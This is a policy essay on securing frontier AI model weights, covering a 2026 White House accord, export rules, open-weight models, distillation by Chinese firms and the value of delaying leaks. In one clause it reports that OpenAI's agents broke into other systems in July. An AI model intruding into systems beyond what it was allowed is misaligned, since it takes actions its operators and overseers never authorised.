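The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI) is voluntary. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. On 3 December the companies agreed that each should have an internal team, an auditor and a timetable for technical controls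 by the end of the month. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will also aim to have its board committee meet by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The accord's controls mainly concern what models can do and whether they break into other systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July. They don't require companies to report stolen weights. Amazon and Microsoft, which run other companies' models on their servers, have not signed the accord. An auditor could still find poor security at one of the six signatories and press the company to fix it, but would have no authority over the next contractor to receive a copy of the weights.

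Unsettled definitions can delay even a clear reporting duty. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed that four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report. A law on weights could avoid some of this delay by naming the event that must be reported. For example, it could require a report whenever a holder has good reason to think that an unauthorised person has copied the file.

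### The withdrawn export rule and the dispute over open weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Companies based in 18 allied countries and territories would have faced lighter requirements. The rule exempted published weights and closed models less capable than the best open one. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

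Under the exemption, a company might have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil, but it could have published them to the whole world without one. The department exempted published weights because an export licence is a poor way to control a file that anybody can download. This left the decision to publish with each developer.

American officials are now debating whether to restrict open-weight models as well. In August, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that the administration might extend its framework for evaluating closed models to open ones. The government had kept that framework private, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee the most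 capable models in public. Secrecy is a particular problem if the aim is to bring the weakest developers up to standard, because small laboratories cannot follow rules they are not allowed to read.

Testing would not necessarily stop a dangerous release. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal to require developers to submit models to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend heavily on how many staff CAISI had.

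Technology companies defended open weights in a letter dated 24 July, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They recall the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose successors wrote software that now supports most of the internet and the US military. In Microsoft's copy of the letter (2026), they argue that a strong open ecosystem matters more to American leadership than any single leading model, because people can inspect open models, alter them and run them on their own machines. This is a good argument against restricting open models in general, but it is much less persuasive for the few models that might give serious help to someone planning a pandemic.

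### Capable models from other countries

If the United States forbade only its own developers to publish dangerous models, people could still download Chinese ones, though a ban on hosting them would make that less convenient. American developers would lose users to foreign competitors, and the world would be only slightly safer.

If each of the ten companies has a 1% yearly risk of a leak, perfect security at one of them lowers the yearly chance of any leak by about 0.9 percentage points. If a foreign developer also has a 90% chance of publishing an equally capable model within the year, perfect security at one company lowers the chance that the ability becomes public by only about 0.09 points, so the strict country gets a tenth of the benefit for the same cost.

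This is a strong reason to seek an agreement with other governments, and few would have to join. The ballast convention needed dozens of countries because ships are registered all over the world. Only a few companies in even fewer countries can train the most capable models, so an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of them. Each government would also be protecting its own population, since a pandemic would not stay in the country where it began. Z.AI, one of the main Chinese developers of open models, has already helped write a framework for managing their risks. This suggests that the subject is open to discussion, though it does not show that Z.AI would hold back a profitable model.

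Compliance would be harder to verify for model weights than for ships. An inspector can sample ballast water at the dock, but a government that tests another country's model needs access to it before publication. After publication, anyone can check whether the developer broke the agreement, but the weights can no longer be recalled. The agreement would therefore have to rely on advance testing by people both sides trusted, and on penalties large enough to deter developers from breaking it.

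### Distillation

A rival can copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, published an advisory about Chinese companies that do this on a large scale. The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique in general, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

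The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, they found that the six companies had taken billions of tokens from millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The Chinese government probably knew about this, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Moonshot publishes Kimi K3 and Z.AI publishes GLM-5.2, so abilities that first appeared in a closed American model could end up in a file that anyone can download.

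Rules that protect the weights do little to prevent this. A ten-megabit cap on outgoing traffic would hold up a theft of Kimi K3 for two weeks, but it would let a billion tokens of answers out in about an hour. The state reporting laws do not help either, because they cover access to weights and a customer receives only answers.

Developers can check who their customers are, limit how many questions each one asks, and hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training other models. These measures inconvenience honest customers. They also have the same weakest-link problem as the weights, because a company that loses access to Claude can turn to GPT or Gemini. The least careful seller therefore largely determines how well all of them are protected. Sellers could share information about suspicious accounts, as banks do about fraud.

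Distilling a model is still less effective than stealing its weights. The rival needs a capable model of its own to start from, many chips, and time to train, and the result is often weaker than the original. If the original refuses to explain how to make a virus, its answers will not directly teach the new model how, although better general reasoning may help the new model work it out. A thief who copies the weights gets the original's full capabilities immediately and can remove the refusals.

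It is also unclear how much the Chinese companies depend on distillation. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies call it the "critical core" of the companies' strategy, but the number of tokens extracted does not show how good the models would have been without them. If the agencies are right, the gap between closed and open models is only four months partly because access controls are lax, and tighter controls could lengthen it.

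### What a delay is worth

Supporters of strict rules can accept that every dangerous ability will eventually become public and still want to delay it, which doesn't require perfect security. If other developers will publish a comparable model in four months, the ten companies have to prevent a leak for only those four months. If each company has a 1% yearly risk of a leak, the chance of at least one leak in that time is 3.3%. If one company's yearly risk is 20% instead, the chance rises to 9.9%, so the rules would still probably preserve the full delay.

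If nobody published a comparable model for four years, the corresponding chances would be 33% and 71%. A careless holder therefore does the most damage when an ability would otherwise stay scarce for a long time. An international agreement not to publish certain models would create that situation, so it would also need to set security standards for the holders.

The value of the delay depends on whether defenders use it to prepare. Suppose they need 12 months to prepare for a new kind of attack and can start as soon as the developer discovers the danger. Once the weights are public, misuse costs $3 billion a month until the defenders finish. If the weights become public immediately, the harm is $36 billion. A four-month delay cuts it to $24 billion, which is worthwhile if honest users lose less than $3 billion per month of waiting. But if the developer keeps the danger to itself and defenders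 start only when the weights appear, the harm is still $36 billion and begins four months later.
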